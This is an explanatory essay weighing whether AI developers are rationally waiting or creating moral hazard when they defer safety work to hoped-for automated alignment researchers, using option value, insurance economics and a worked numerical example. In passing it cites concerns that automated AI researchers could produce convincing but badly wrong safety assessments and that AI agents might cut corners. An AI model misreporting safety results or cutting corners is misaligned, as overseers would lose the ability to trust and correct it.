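# Waiting for better AI safety tools: when delay is rational and when it is moral hazard

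## Option value, moral hazard and the plan to automate alignment

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, do not yet know how to make far more capable systems safe. Many of them plan to have AI do much of the research, so that each generation of systems helps make the next one safe. Developers regard this as sensible because a future AI system may do in weeks what takes a human team years, so safety work left until then would take less effort and achieve more. Economists call the gain from waiting sensibly "option value". Critics reply that anyone can promise a later fix, and that most of the people who would suffer if it never came have no part in the promise. They call the plan a moral hazard, the economists' term for taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss.

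### The plan and its critics

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), a plain-language account of human-AI cooperation, gives two reasons why a system that does its best can still do the wrong thing. People cannot easily communicate everything they want, and the system takes on goals from several sources, some of which contradict each other. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human experts, because people may be unable to judge such a system by its work.

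Automated alignment means having AI systems do the research needed to align later, more capable ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, with AI taking over a growing fraction of the research as it improves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the idea at length in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His intermediate target is an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build the research system and then have its help, and they might be able to build the research system even if they couldn't build the superintelligence. He also argues that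 once AI speeds up research on making AI more capable, safety research that still depends on scarce and slow humans will fall behind. Humans can continue to check the results under this plan.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same plan as an admission of defeat. It argues that companies are relying on a technique nobody has ever used to solve a problem of unknown difficulty that they do not expect to solve themselves. Bowkis and colleagues raise the more technical concern that even automated researchers that are not trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong.

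Neither of these is yet a charge of moral hazard, since a plan can be bad without other people bearing the consequences. Carlsmith discusses two objections that come closer. One is that the plan gives an excuse to people who want to push ahead with dangerous development. The other is that talk of handing the problem to AI makes everyone complacent about the work humans still have to do. He concedes that both could happen, but argues that people should judge the idea on its merits and find other ways to prevent its misuse. To guard against complacency, he demands a detailed account of how a responsible handover would work. He also thinks restraint in building more capable systems remains extremely important even if the automation succeeds. A supporter like Carlsmith and a critic may therefore agree that AI should do safety research, but disagree about what developers will do while they wait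 for it.

### When waiting has value

Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known or better tools exist. The idea entered environmental economics through two articles about irreversible losses. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied activities with uncertain environmental costs in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) independently studied the same problem in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

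Suppose that a government can flood a valley to build a dam. The dam is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 more than the valley or 6 less, and a survey will show which within a year. Building now has an expected value of 2. If the government waits, it will build only if the survey favours the dam, so waiting has an expected value of 5 minus the cost of the year's delay. Waiting is better if the delay costs less than 3. In symbols, with *v* for the net value of the dam and *c* for the cost of delay, building now yields E[*v*] and waiting yields E[max(*v*, 0)] − *c*. This reasoning is clearest for all-or-nothing choices. Later economists found that when the government can choose how large a dam to build, the prospect of learning does not always favour delay.

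Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). *Beyond Puts and Calls*, an article on using option pricing in everyday decisions, explains that their analysis covers decisions that are irreversible, can be postponed and have uncertain outcomes. Whoever commits today loses the option of deciding tomorrow, and should count that loss against committing. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* applies this to a firm's spending on plant and equipment, most of which the firm can never recover.

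*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes two measures of the value of waiting. Quasi-option value, developed by environmental economists, is what a decision-maker gains by learning during the delay. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the whole gain from being free to postpone. This broader measure fits AI better, because a developer that delays safety work hopes for better tools as well as better knowledge.

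Waiting has this value only if something changes in the meantime. Without the survey, the government would face the same even chances a year later and would have lost a year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, states the general rule that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, adds that waiting can also help if the action itself becomes more beneficial later. A developer waiting for an automated researcher is counting on both learning more and being able to do more good by acting later.

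The benefits of waiting must also outweigh its drawbacks. According to the same post, delay often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes means missing the chance to act altogether. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, calls governments' version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

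For AI, the most important condition is that the harmful step can still be avoided when the waiting ends. The valley example meets this condition because the government postpones the flood itself. A developer that relies on automated alignment postpones the precaution, and may continue the dangerous activity in the meantime. There is a respectable case for postponing the precaution, since money spent on safety research cannot be recovered and methods devised for today's systems may be useless for later ones. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes the argument in a list of reasons people give against slowing down. If safety work goes best just before someone builds the risky system, developers might do well to approach the point of danger, halt there, and turn to safety research. The argument depends on the halt, because a developer that does not halt has kept its research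 budget flexible but given up the chance to avoid the harm. Arrow and Fisher concluded that, in certain important cases, uncertainty about environmental costs is a reason to restrict the activity somewhat, and it would be odd to cite their work in favour of waiting without mentioning the restriction. For AI, the equivalent restriction is not building or deploying a system because the promised safety tool has not arrived.

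### When waiting is moral hazard

The phrase "moral hazard" became common in the insurance industry in the late nineteenth century. Arrow's 1963 article *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* brought it into economic theory. He wrote that insurance works best when the insured person has no control over the insured event, but that in real life the person always has some control. A fire, for example, may be largely a matter of luck, but carelessness makes it more likely.

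Suppose a homeowner has old kitchen wiring that would be expensive to replace, and insurance that covers the full cost of a fire. The insurer cannot inspect the kitchen every month and would struggle to prove after a fire what the owner knew. So the owner leaves the wiring for another year, when an electrician may be cheaper. An uninsured owner might also wait, but would have good reason to switch off the kitchen circuit until then.

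Moral hazard has three parts, all present in the example: the loss has shifted to someone else, that person cannot observe or enforce the owner's care, and the owner takes less care as a result. This does not require bad character. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* recounts a 1968 reply to Arrow in which the economist Mark Pauly wrote that insured patients who seek more treatment show "not … moral perfidy, but … rational economic behavior". Each patient's extra treatment raises costs for all the other buyers of the insurance, so no single patient has a reason to hold back. Pauly concluded that full insurance is not always best, and Arrow agreed in the same journal.

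The problem also arises outside insurance. In economics, a principal relies on the work of an agent, who knows more about that work than the principal does. Hidden action is conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe or prove. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) models this relationship mathematically. The agent chooses an action, such as how much effort to make, and the result depends on both that action and chance. The principal sees only the result and has to base the agent's pay on it. If the principal could see the action, a contract could penalise the wrong one, and the two parties could share the risk in the way that suited them best. Because the action is hidden, the agent has to carry more risk than would otherwise be ideal. Insurers achieve this with a deductible, the part of each loss that the insured person pays. Holmstrom proved that even under the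 best available contract, the principal would still like the agent to try harder. He also proved that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off, which is the economic case for monitoring. The agent's wealth limits how large a loss any contract can impose.

In the charge of moral hazard, the public is the principal and the developer is the agent. The word "agent" causes some confusion in discussions of AI because it also means an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. *Teaming Up with AI* treats such a system as the agent and the person who delegates to it as the principal, and asks whether the system too might cut corners. Under automated alignment, a developer would be the principal in this sense to the AI systems doing its alignment research, but that relationship is separate from the one between the developer and the public.

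People do not always become careless when the loss falls on others who cannot check how careful they are. Arrow's main subject was medicine, where patients know too little to enforce a standard of care. They rely on trust instead, and the profession's ethics and licensing rules exist partly to justify that trust. A developer's reputation might encourage care in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first in the series that Bengio chairs, allows that the damage from releasing risky models could give companies a stronger long-term reason to invest in safety than competition gives them to neglect it. It also notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. Anyone who alleges moral hazard therefore has to show reduced care, and cannot infer it from the incentives alone.

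### Problems that resemble moral hazard

People often use "moral hazard" for any situation in which someone takes risks with other people's safety. Four other problems are also called moral hazard, and they need different remedies.

An externality is a cost that falls on people who are not party to the decision. When a factory's smoke damages the neighbours' health, the loss is theirs from the start, not one the factory has passed to them. A developer that endangers strangers imposes an externality in the same way. The 2025 report describes many potential harms from AI like this, comparing them to pollution. It separately discusses whether companies that enjoy some protection take more risks, and finds the evidence mixed. There is also moral hazard if someone has taken over a loss that would have been the developer's, or has relied on the developer's care. This could be an insurer, a government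 that would rescue the company, or a legislature that put off a safety law because the company promised to do the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a study of whether insurers could discipline AI developers, also finds moral hazard in firms that own too little to pay for the harm they might cause, because they cannot lose more than they have even though the law assigns them the loss.

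Risk compensation occurs when people take more risk because they feel safer, even though they would still bear the loss. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, and will be in the crash if the brakes are not good enough. Making the driver pay for more of the damage would not address the problem, since the driver already has every reason to avoid a crash. Similarly, a developer might train a more dangerous system because its monitoring has improved. If the developer would suffer the full consequences of a failure, this decision is at worst a misjudgement.

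From outside, honest over-optimism is harder to tell apart from moral hazard. Trout lists optimism and overconfidence among the biases that distort a firm's care even before insurance is involved. A developer that sincerely overrates its chances of automating alignment would wait even if it bore the whole loss, so making it bear more of the loss might not change its mind, but better forecasts might. A developer subject to moral hazard can forecast accurately and still wait too long. Real developers may well have both problems, and each makes the other worse. For example, a hopeful belief is easier to keep if someone else will bear the loss when it proves wrong.

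Adverse selection concerns who takes part in an arrangement, and it can occur without anyone changing their behavior. Arrow described health insurance plans that charge everyone the same premium. A competitor can draw healthy people away by offering them lower premiums, which leaves the original plan with the sick, although nobody has become less careful. Similarly, an investor who cannot tell cautious AI companies from reckless ones may end up funding the reckless ones, even if the money would not change how any company behaves.

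### Three questions to ask of any delay

Whose knowledge and incentives matter depends on who decides to wait, which may be a donor, a company's board or a regulator. A developer that postpones its own safety work also decides for people who never agreed to the delay.

A decision-maker who waits for a better safety tool risks a failure if the tool does not come. The decision-maker's cost share is the fraction of the total loss from that failure that they would bear. An uninsured homeowner bears nearly all the financial loss from a fire, and a fully insured one almost none. How small the share must be before waiting becomes dangerous depends on the probabilities and the sums at stake.

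If the tool does not come, someone must be able and willing to hold back. Ability depends partly on authority, since a safety team that cannot stop a release cannot hold back on the company's behalf. Willingness is harder to establish in advance. When the time comes to decide, a company may have rivals close behind it and investors waiting for revenue, and the 2025 report warns that markets with high fixed costs and low marginal costs tend to create competitive pressure against spending on safety. Carlsmith favours automated alignment partly because he doubts that the world could sustain a long pause. But a developer that adopts the plan for that reason has to say what it will do if the automated researchers are not good enough.

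## A worked example: one developer decides when to do safety work

An invented example shows how the answers to these three questions combine. Its figures were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for a real company. The unit could be a million dollars or a billion.

A developer is building an AI system that will cause harm of 1,000 if it fails. The developer can do the safety work now, with current methods, at a cost of 60. That leaves a 10% chance of failure, so the expected total of cost and harm is 60 + 0.10 × 1,000 = 160. Or the developer can wait for a better tool, such as an automated alignment researcher, which will arrive with probability *p*. With the tool, the work costs 10 and leaves a 2% chance of failure, so the expected total is 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30.

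If the tool does not arrive, the developer must choose again. It can delay deployment, which costs 150, and do the present-day work after all, for a total of 310. Or it can deploy the system without any safety work, which costs nothing up front but carries a 50% chance of failure, for an expected total of 500.

| Course of action | Research and delay | Chance of failure | Expected total | Paid by a developer that bears 5% of the harm |
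|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work now | 60 | 10% | 160 | 65 |
| Wait, tool arrives | 10 | 2% | 30 | 11 |
| Wait, no tool, hold back | 210 | 10% | 310 | 215 |
| Wait, no tool, deploy anyway | 0 | 50% | 500 | 25 |

### When the developer bears every cost

At the second decision, holding back costs 310 and deploying anyway costs 500, so a developer that pays for everything will hold back if it can. Its expected total cost of waiting is therefore 30*p* + 310(1 − *p*), or 310 − 280*p*. This is less than 160, the total cost of working now, when *p* is above 150/280, or about 0.54.

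Suppose the same developer knows that it cannot hold back, perhaps because it has promised its investors a release date. Waiting then costs 30*p* + 500(1 − *p*), or 500 − 470*p*, which is less than the cost of working now only when *p* is above 340/470, or about 0.72. Between these two thresholds, the right time to do the work depends on what the developer will do if the tool doesn't arrive. At *p* = 0.6, for example, waiting costs 142 for a developer that will hold back and 218 for one that won't.

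At *p* = 0.8 both developers should wait, but their expected totals are 86 and 124. The difference of 38 is the value of being able to hold back, which gives a one-in-five chance of saving 190. This ability is worth most, about 53, when *p* is near 0.72. In this example it is worth nothing below 0.54, because the developer does the work now and never needs to hold back.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models a decision-maker who has a finished but possibly dangerous system, tests it repeatedly, and either launches it or keeps working depending on the results. Testing improves the expected outcome, but he adds that its value depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to let the results change what they do.

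People who want a project to go ahead may deliberately remove the ability to stop it. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) reports that Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, had construction of the Sydney Opera House begin before the drawings or the funds were complete. According to a later premier, Cahill told his staff to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this". The building opened ten years late and cost 102 million Australian dollars, against an initial budget of seven million.

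### When most of the harm falls on others

Suppose instead that the developer bears all the costs of research and delay but only a share *s* of any harm. Working now costs it 60 + 100*s*. If it waits and the tool arrives, its cost is 10 + 20*s*. If it waits and the tool does not arrive, its cost is 210 + 100*s* if it holds back, or 500*s* if it deploys anyway.

At *s* = 5%, working now costs the developer 65. Waiting costs it 11 if the tool arrives and 25 if it doesn't, since it would then deploy anyway at 25 rather than hold back at 215. Both figures are below 65, so the developer waits whatever *p* is, even if it knows the tool will never come. If the tool doesn't come, other people bear 475 of the 500 in expected harm. Even if delay were free, the developer would not hold back, because the present-day work would still cost it 65, against 25 for deploying.

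The developer's choice depends on *s*, the share of the harm it bears. Deploying with no safety work is cheaper for it than working now whenever 500*s* is less than 60 + 100*s*, which holds when *s* is below 15%. Such a developer never does the present-day work voluntarily. At higher shares, the choice also depends on *p*. At *p* = 0.5, waiting and deploying anyway costs 5 + 260*s* on average, so the developer works now only if *s* is above about 34%. If it has waited and the tool has failed to arrive, it holds back only if 500*s* is more than 210 + 100*s*, which means *s* must be above 52.5%.

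A share large enough to get the work done in one situation may therefore be too small in another. With a share of 40%, the developer works now at *p* = 0.5, which is also the best choice for everyone together. At *p* = 0.8 it waits, which is again best for everyone together, but if it is unlucky it deploys an unsafe system.

A developer's cost share can be small for several reasons. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models companies that deploy AI agents despite the risk of security breaches. It sets the total damage from a breach at 1 + *e* times the company's own loss, so a share of 5% corresponds to *e* = 19, with outsiders losing 19 times as much as the company. In the model, companies left to themselves deploy at least as much as would be best for society. Even when the law would make a company pay, it has less incentive to invest in safety if harms are diffuse, delayed or hard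 to trace to their source, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The size of the company also matters. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it owns too little to pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell (2005) shows that judgment-proof parties take too little care and also engage in the risky activity too often. A developer with assets of 50 can pay at most 5% of a harm of 1,000 and 0.5% of a harm of 10,000. A later section estimates this share for a real developer, Anthropic.

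Nineteenth-century New England provides a good test of whether real decision-makers respond to their cost share in this way, because the law reduced the share for some bankers and not for others. Bank presidents held large stakes in their banks, and when a bank became insolvent the authorities could seize more of their assets to repay creditors. New marital property laws shielded part of the household's wealth from these claims, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) found in *For Richer, for Poorer* that banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also delayed recognising their losses, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which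 makes it more likely that liability was the cause. Bankers differ from AI developers, but they were also deciding whether to deal with a problem now or later.

### What an observer can learn from the delay

At *p* = 0.8, a responsible planner who bears all of the harm and a developer who bears 5% of it both wait. In this example, they act differently only if the tool fails to arrive, in which case the developer deploys and the planner does not. The tool arrives four times out of five, and an observer then cannot tell which of them made the decision, so delay alone does not prove moral hazard.

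At *p* = 0.6, the developer waits when its share of the harm is low or high, and works now in between. Below about 48%, it waits because it can leave most of the harm to others. Between 48% and 62.5%, it works now. Above 62.5%, it waits because it would hold back if the tool failed and, given that, the tool is worth waiting for. A critic therefore could not rank developers by responsibility using only the dates they began safety work.

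Comparing many developers would not, on its own, show whether having a small cost share causes delay. Insurance economists have long looked for a link between how much coverage people buy and how many claims they make. Cohen and Siegelman (2009), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, review this research and explain that either moral hazard or adverse selection can produce the link, so telling them apart takes further evidence. Similarly, if AI companies with the smallest cost shares delayed the most, their low exposure might have made them careless, or people who were already careless might have chosen to set up companies with little to lose.

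Optimism is harder still to rule out. A developer that bears every cost might believe that *p* is 0.9 when it is really 0.3. It then waits because it expects waiting to cost 58. The true expected cost is 226, so it should have done the work for 160. From outside, its behavior looks the same as that of the developer with a 5% share, although it has shifted no loss to anyone else.

If the tool doesn't arrive, this optimist holds back, provided it was wrong only about *p*. But people who overrate the tool may well overrate the system too. A developer that puts the chance of failure below 31%, when it is really 50%, will expect to lose less by deploying than the 310 it would lose by holding back, so it will deploy even though it bears the whole loss. Deploying without the promised tool is therefore much better evidence of moral hazard than delay is, but it isn't proof.

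There is good evidence that people who could profit from others' losses can be sincerely mistaken. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into investments and sold them on, and many critics suspected that the people doing this knew the housing market was about to collapse. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined how midlevel managers in this business bought and sold their own homes in 2004–2006. On average they neither timed the market nor bought cautiously, and certain groups were especially aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing. They acted as though they expected no crash, even with their own homes at stake. Their incentives may still have encouraged that belief. *Distorted beliefs and financial sector*, a column by the same researchers about this work, mentions wishful thinking and groupthink as possible sources of such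 beliefs.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute many bad forecasts for large construction projects to "delusion" or "deception". For delusion they recommend ignoring the details of the project and asking how similar projects turned out. They cite a study of 44 chemical plants that used new processes, in which the final cost was more than twice the initial estimate. For deception they recommend transparency, accountability and better incentives. A developer could apply the remedy for delusion to its own estimate of *p* by asking how often comparable research tools arrived on time, though it is not obvious what is comparable to an automated alignment researcher.

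A reliable way to make the developer hold back when the tool has not arrived would improve matters whatever its motive. In the example, this changes the first decision as well as the second. A developer with a 5% share must now expect to pay 215 instead of 25 if the tool fails, so it waits only if *p* is above about 0.74 and otherwise does the safety work now. At *p* = 0.8 it still waits, but having to hold back costs it an extra 38 on average and saves everyone else 76.

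### Not knowing the chance of success

The example treats *p* as known, but nobody knows the real figure. Someone who only wants the lowest expected total needs just the average of *p*, because the totals change in proportion to it. Suppose a planner who can hold back thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. The average is 0.55, so waiting has an expected total of 156 and narrowly beats working now. Finding out the true figure first would reduce the expected total to 109, because the planner would work now if *p* were 0.2 and wait if it were 0.9. Research that establishes how promising the tool is can therefore be worth doing even if it doesn't bring the tool any closer.

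A planner who needs to be certain that waiting is right must be able to rule out any *p* below 0.54, whatever the average. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies this problem for a regulator that wants to guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly risk of losing control of AI and a 12-month limit on the delay to each advance. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan uses a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the regulator cannot rule out research productivity below 57% of the level the scenario assumes, no policy can guarantee both promises. If it can rule out anything below 69%, it can keep both by devoting all computing power to safety for the first year, but customers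 would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss falls to about 4% if the regulator can be sure that research is at least as productive as assumed.

Evidence from today's systems may not narrow the range much. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, remains optimistic but conceded in January 2026 that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not yet truly superhuman (quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*).

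A developer may also be unable to tell whether the tool has arrived, because safety assessments can be misleading, as Bowkis and colleagues warn. Suppose that at *p* = 0.8 some of the tools that seem to work do not, and that a developer relying on one of these faces the full 50% chance of failure. If more than about 19% of apparent successes are false, waiting is worse than working now, even for a developer that bears every cost and is fully willing to hold back. Such a developer would not hold back in these cases, because it would believe it had the tool.

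### Harms that money cannot repair

The figure of 1,000 implies that enough money would make up for the harm. That is doubtful for deaths and makes no sense for human extinction, after which nobody could pay or receive damages. Gan avoids the problem by reporting the risk of catastrophe and the loss of services separately, without converting one into the other.

At *p* = 0.8, working now costs 60 in research and leaves a 10% chance of failure. Waiting with the ability to hold back costs 50 on average in research and delay, and leaves a 3.6% chance. It is better on both counts, so preferring it doesn't require putting a price on the harm. Waiting and deploying anyway costs only 8 but leaves an 11.6% chance of failure, which is higher than for working now and stays higher unless *p* is above about 0.83. The earlier threshold of 0.72 is lower because it allows savings on research to offset extra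 risk, a trade that people outside the company might reasonably refuse.

In a race, the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone, including the developer's own staff, may not make the developer more cautious. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that would hit every competitor equally does not deter any of them from deploying first.

### What the delay costs

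Holding back is the right choice in the example only because the loss from delay is 150. If that loss were more than 340, deploying anyway would have the lower expected total loss, even for a developer that bore every loss itself. A developer that believes people are missing out on enormous benefits while they wait for advanced AI will therefore deploy, as will one that can leave the harm to others.

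Bostrom holds something close to this belief. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could raise the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40. Once he allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, some delay is usually best in his model when the initial risk is high, though typically less than ten years. It is better to launch sooner if safety progress is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk very little, or if it is very fast, because a short wait is enough. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

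These results count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which also counted future generations, found that even very long delays could be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Writing at 58, he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Critics and developers may therefore disagree in good faith about how much harm delay does, but a developer that relies on a high estimate ought to state it before the tool is due.

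The example also assumes that nothing dangerous happens while the developer holds back. In Gan's scenario, existing systems continue to pose a risk during a pause. That risk is small if the pause comes early, because the systems are still weak. Near the end of the 18 months of full-speed development, the systems already running are so dangerous that a pause with the usual level of safety research does more harm than good. A developer that plans to hold back at the last moment may therefore wait too long.

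Sometimes the best way to learn about a danger is to deploy the system. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that slowing down makes no sense for harms that only real use can reveal, such as job losses, provided that the deployment can be reversed. If the developer in the example could withdraw a failing system after a fifth of the harm had occurred, deploying without safety work would cost 100 on average, less than doing the safety work now. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find a middle course, in which society adopts a risky technology gradually while learning about its dangers. Neither approach helps with a failure that is irreversible from the start.

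### Early work that makes the later tool more useful

In the example, the developer either does all the work now or does none of it until later. In practice, some early work makes the tool more likely to arrive. Suppose that spending 20 now would raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.7. A planner who bears every cost and can hold back would then expect a total cost of 134, including the 20, which is less than the 160 for doing all the work now or the 170 for only waiting.

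*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies deciding when to adopt AI. If a company expects much better AI soon, full deployment today becomes less attractive compared with waiting, but small pilot projects become more attractive, as long as they teach skills the company can use with later systems. Carlsmith expects something similar in alignment research. He thinks people can evaluate experimental work fairly well, and that automating it first would help a great deal with automating the more conceptual work, which is harder to check.

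How much safety research to do early depends on how long its results stay useful. Gan compares different starting dates for a 12-month pause devoted to safety research. If research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, an immediate pause is best, and reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. This holds even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Waiting for stronger models gives a real advantage only if research becomes more productive and half of the early knowledge also goes out of date. The best starting date is then the ninth month, and the remaining risk is 27% instead of 30%. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, but they suggest that the prospect of better tools is not reason enough by itself to put off safety research.

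An observer can also look for early work before the tool is due. A planner who bears every cost and can hold back would pay up to 28 to raise *p* by a tenth. The developer with a 5% share would pay no more than 1.4, because it saves only 14 if the tool arrives. Both wait, but only the planner has a strong reason to use the time to make the tool more likely to arrive.

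## Donors and researchers deciding when to pay for AI safety work

Charitable donors also pay for AI safety research, and independent researchers choose whether to do it now or later. Unlike developers, they have no product to release and don't profit from delay, so any good reason for them to wait must come from the research itself.

### A computation that finishes sooner if it starts later

In the 1990s, some scientific calculations would have taken a computer years. The computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling about every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, asked whether a team with such a calculation should buy a computer at once or wait and buy a faster one later. The paper is playful, but its mathematics is sound.

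Suppose that a job would take *T* years on today's best affordable computer. If the team waits *t* years before buying, its computer will be 2^(*t*/1.5) times as fast, and the job will finish after

*t* + *T* · 2^(−*t*/1.5) years.

Waiting delays the start of a calculation but shortens its running time. If the calculation would take *T* years when started now, the first day of delay shortens it by about 0.46*T* days, where 0.46 is ln 2 divided by 1.5. Waiting saves time overall only if 0.46*T* is more than 1, which means *T* is more than 1.5/ln 2 years, or about 26 months. A shorter calculation finishes soonest if the team starts it immediately.

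If a job would take more than 26 months on today's computer, the team should wait until a new computer could do it in 26 months. The best wait is 2.16 × ln(*T*/2.16) years, where *T* is the number of years the job would take on today's computer and 2.16 is 26 months in years. For a four-year job, the team should wait about 1.3 years, and it would finish about 3.5 years from now. A team that waited three years would still finish no later than one that started at once, because its computer would be four times as fast. A job that would take a century on today's computer would finish in about ten and a half years, including a wait of a little over eight.

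The case for waiting is unusually clear here because the team waiting for better computers is also the one that gets its results late if waiting was a mistake, and nothing is lost in the meantime. Other people improve the computers, so the team's idleness does not slow the progress it is relying on.

The wait saves time only if computers keep improving as the team expects. *Simulations* (2012), an article on the pitfalls of computer simulation, repeats the calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If computers stopped improving as soon as the team began its 1.3-year wait, the four-year job would finish 1.3 years late. A successful wait saves only half a year, so the trend needs nearly a three-in-four chance of continuing for the wait to be worthwhile.

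A team that waits also has nothing to show at first, and a team that starts the four-year job at once will be ahead for the first 2.9 years. That lead hardly matters for a calculation that is useless until it is finished, but it could matter a great deal in safety research, where the danger may arrive before the work is complete.

Starting early can also be worthwhile even when a later machine would be far better. *Computational Asteroseismology*, which uses the vibrations of stars to study their interiors, describes a parallel computer that its team had built for this work. Processor speeds had quadrupled after it was built, and 16 new processors would have matched the whole machine. But the old computer had already made the team's method feasible.

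### Which kinds of safety work can wait

Unlike running a computation, doing some safety research changes what people can do later. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project about when to work on reducing existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). He described one effect that favours later work and four that favour earlier work.

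He called the effect that favours later work "nearsightedness", because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safe, only to find that another part of the problem mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. A person who waits can choose a project with better information.

Course setting favours earlier work. If donors are paying to train the wrong kind of specialist, they waste less money the sooner they find out. Self-improvement also favours earlier work, because a student who takes a degree at the beginning of a career has more years to use it, and an organisation benefits more from becoming efficient early.

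Growth in the number of people working on a problem is the effect most like saving money. Ord noted that an investment earning a few percent a year could buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. He thought recruiting could do much better, and that an hour spent on it early might well produce a hundred hours of later work. Growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

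The last effect is serial depth. Some tasks have many steps that people have to complete in order, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If safety research is like this, a large budget in the final year cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this effect, since the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that doing specific research then had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later, partly because people might have built tools by that time that made it easier. Using the same labour for growth or for finding a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. These were guesses,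 and he called for more quantitative work.

In practice, the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Ord accepted that some early research would be needed to find out whether a risk was credible and to interest academics and donors. A commenter on the article went further, arguing that people attract researchers by doing interesting research, and that those who only talk about it attract others who like to talk.

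The advice also depended on having plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He therefore expected most of the risk to be about 25 to 35 years away. Growth achieves far less over a shorter period. A movement growing by 20% a year would be about 2.5 times as large after five years, but more than 200 times as large after 30 if nothing slowed it.

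In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The earlier survey covered a slightly different milestone, but its date is close to Ord's. The main change is that 12 years have passed since 2014. The decade that Ord wanted to devote mostly to preparation is over, so even his 2014 argument now favours more specific research.

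His new forecast is also very uncertain. He gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now, and about a 20% chance that it will arrive within five years. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival, because the world would be least ready for one. He adds that safety research is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of doing it now.

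Ord also rejects waiting until the date becomes clearer. He argues that the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen, and that by then only hasty and blunt responses will be possible. If he is right, such a delay would have no option value.

Slow projects can still be worthwhile despite a one-in-five chance of being too late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, so the possibility of early AI reduces its expected value by only about a fifth. He thinks people who already worry about AI may be neglecting work that takes five years or more to pay off. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities and which more than 10,000 people have since joined. He chose that example knowing it had succeeded, and many other projects never grow. Still, shorter timelines weaken the case for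 postponing specific research much more than the case for investing in people and institutions.

### How quickly to spend the money

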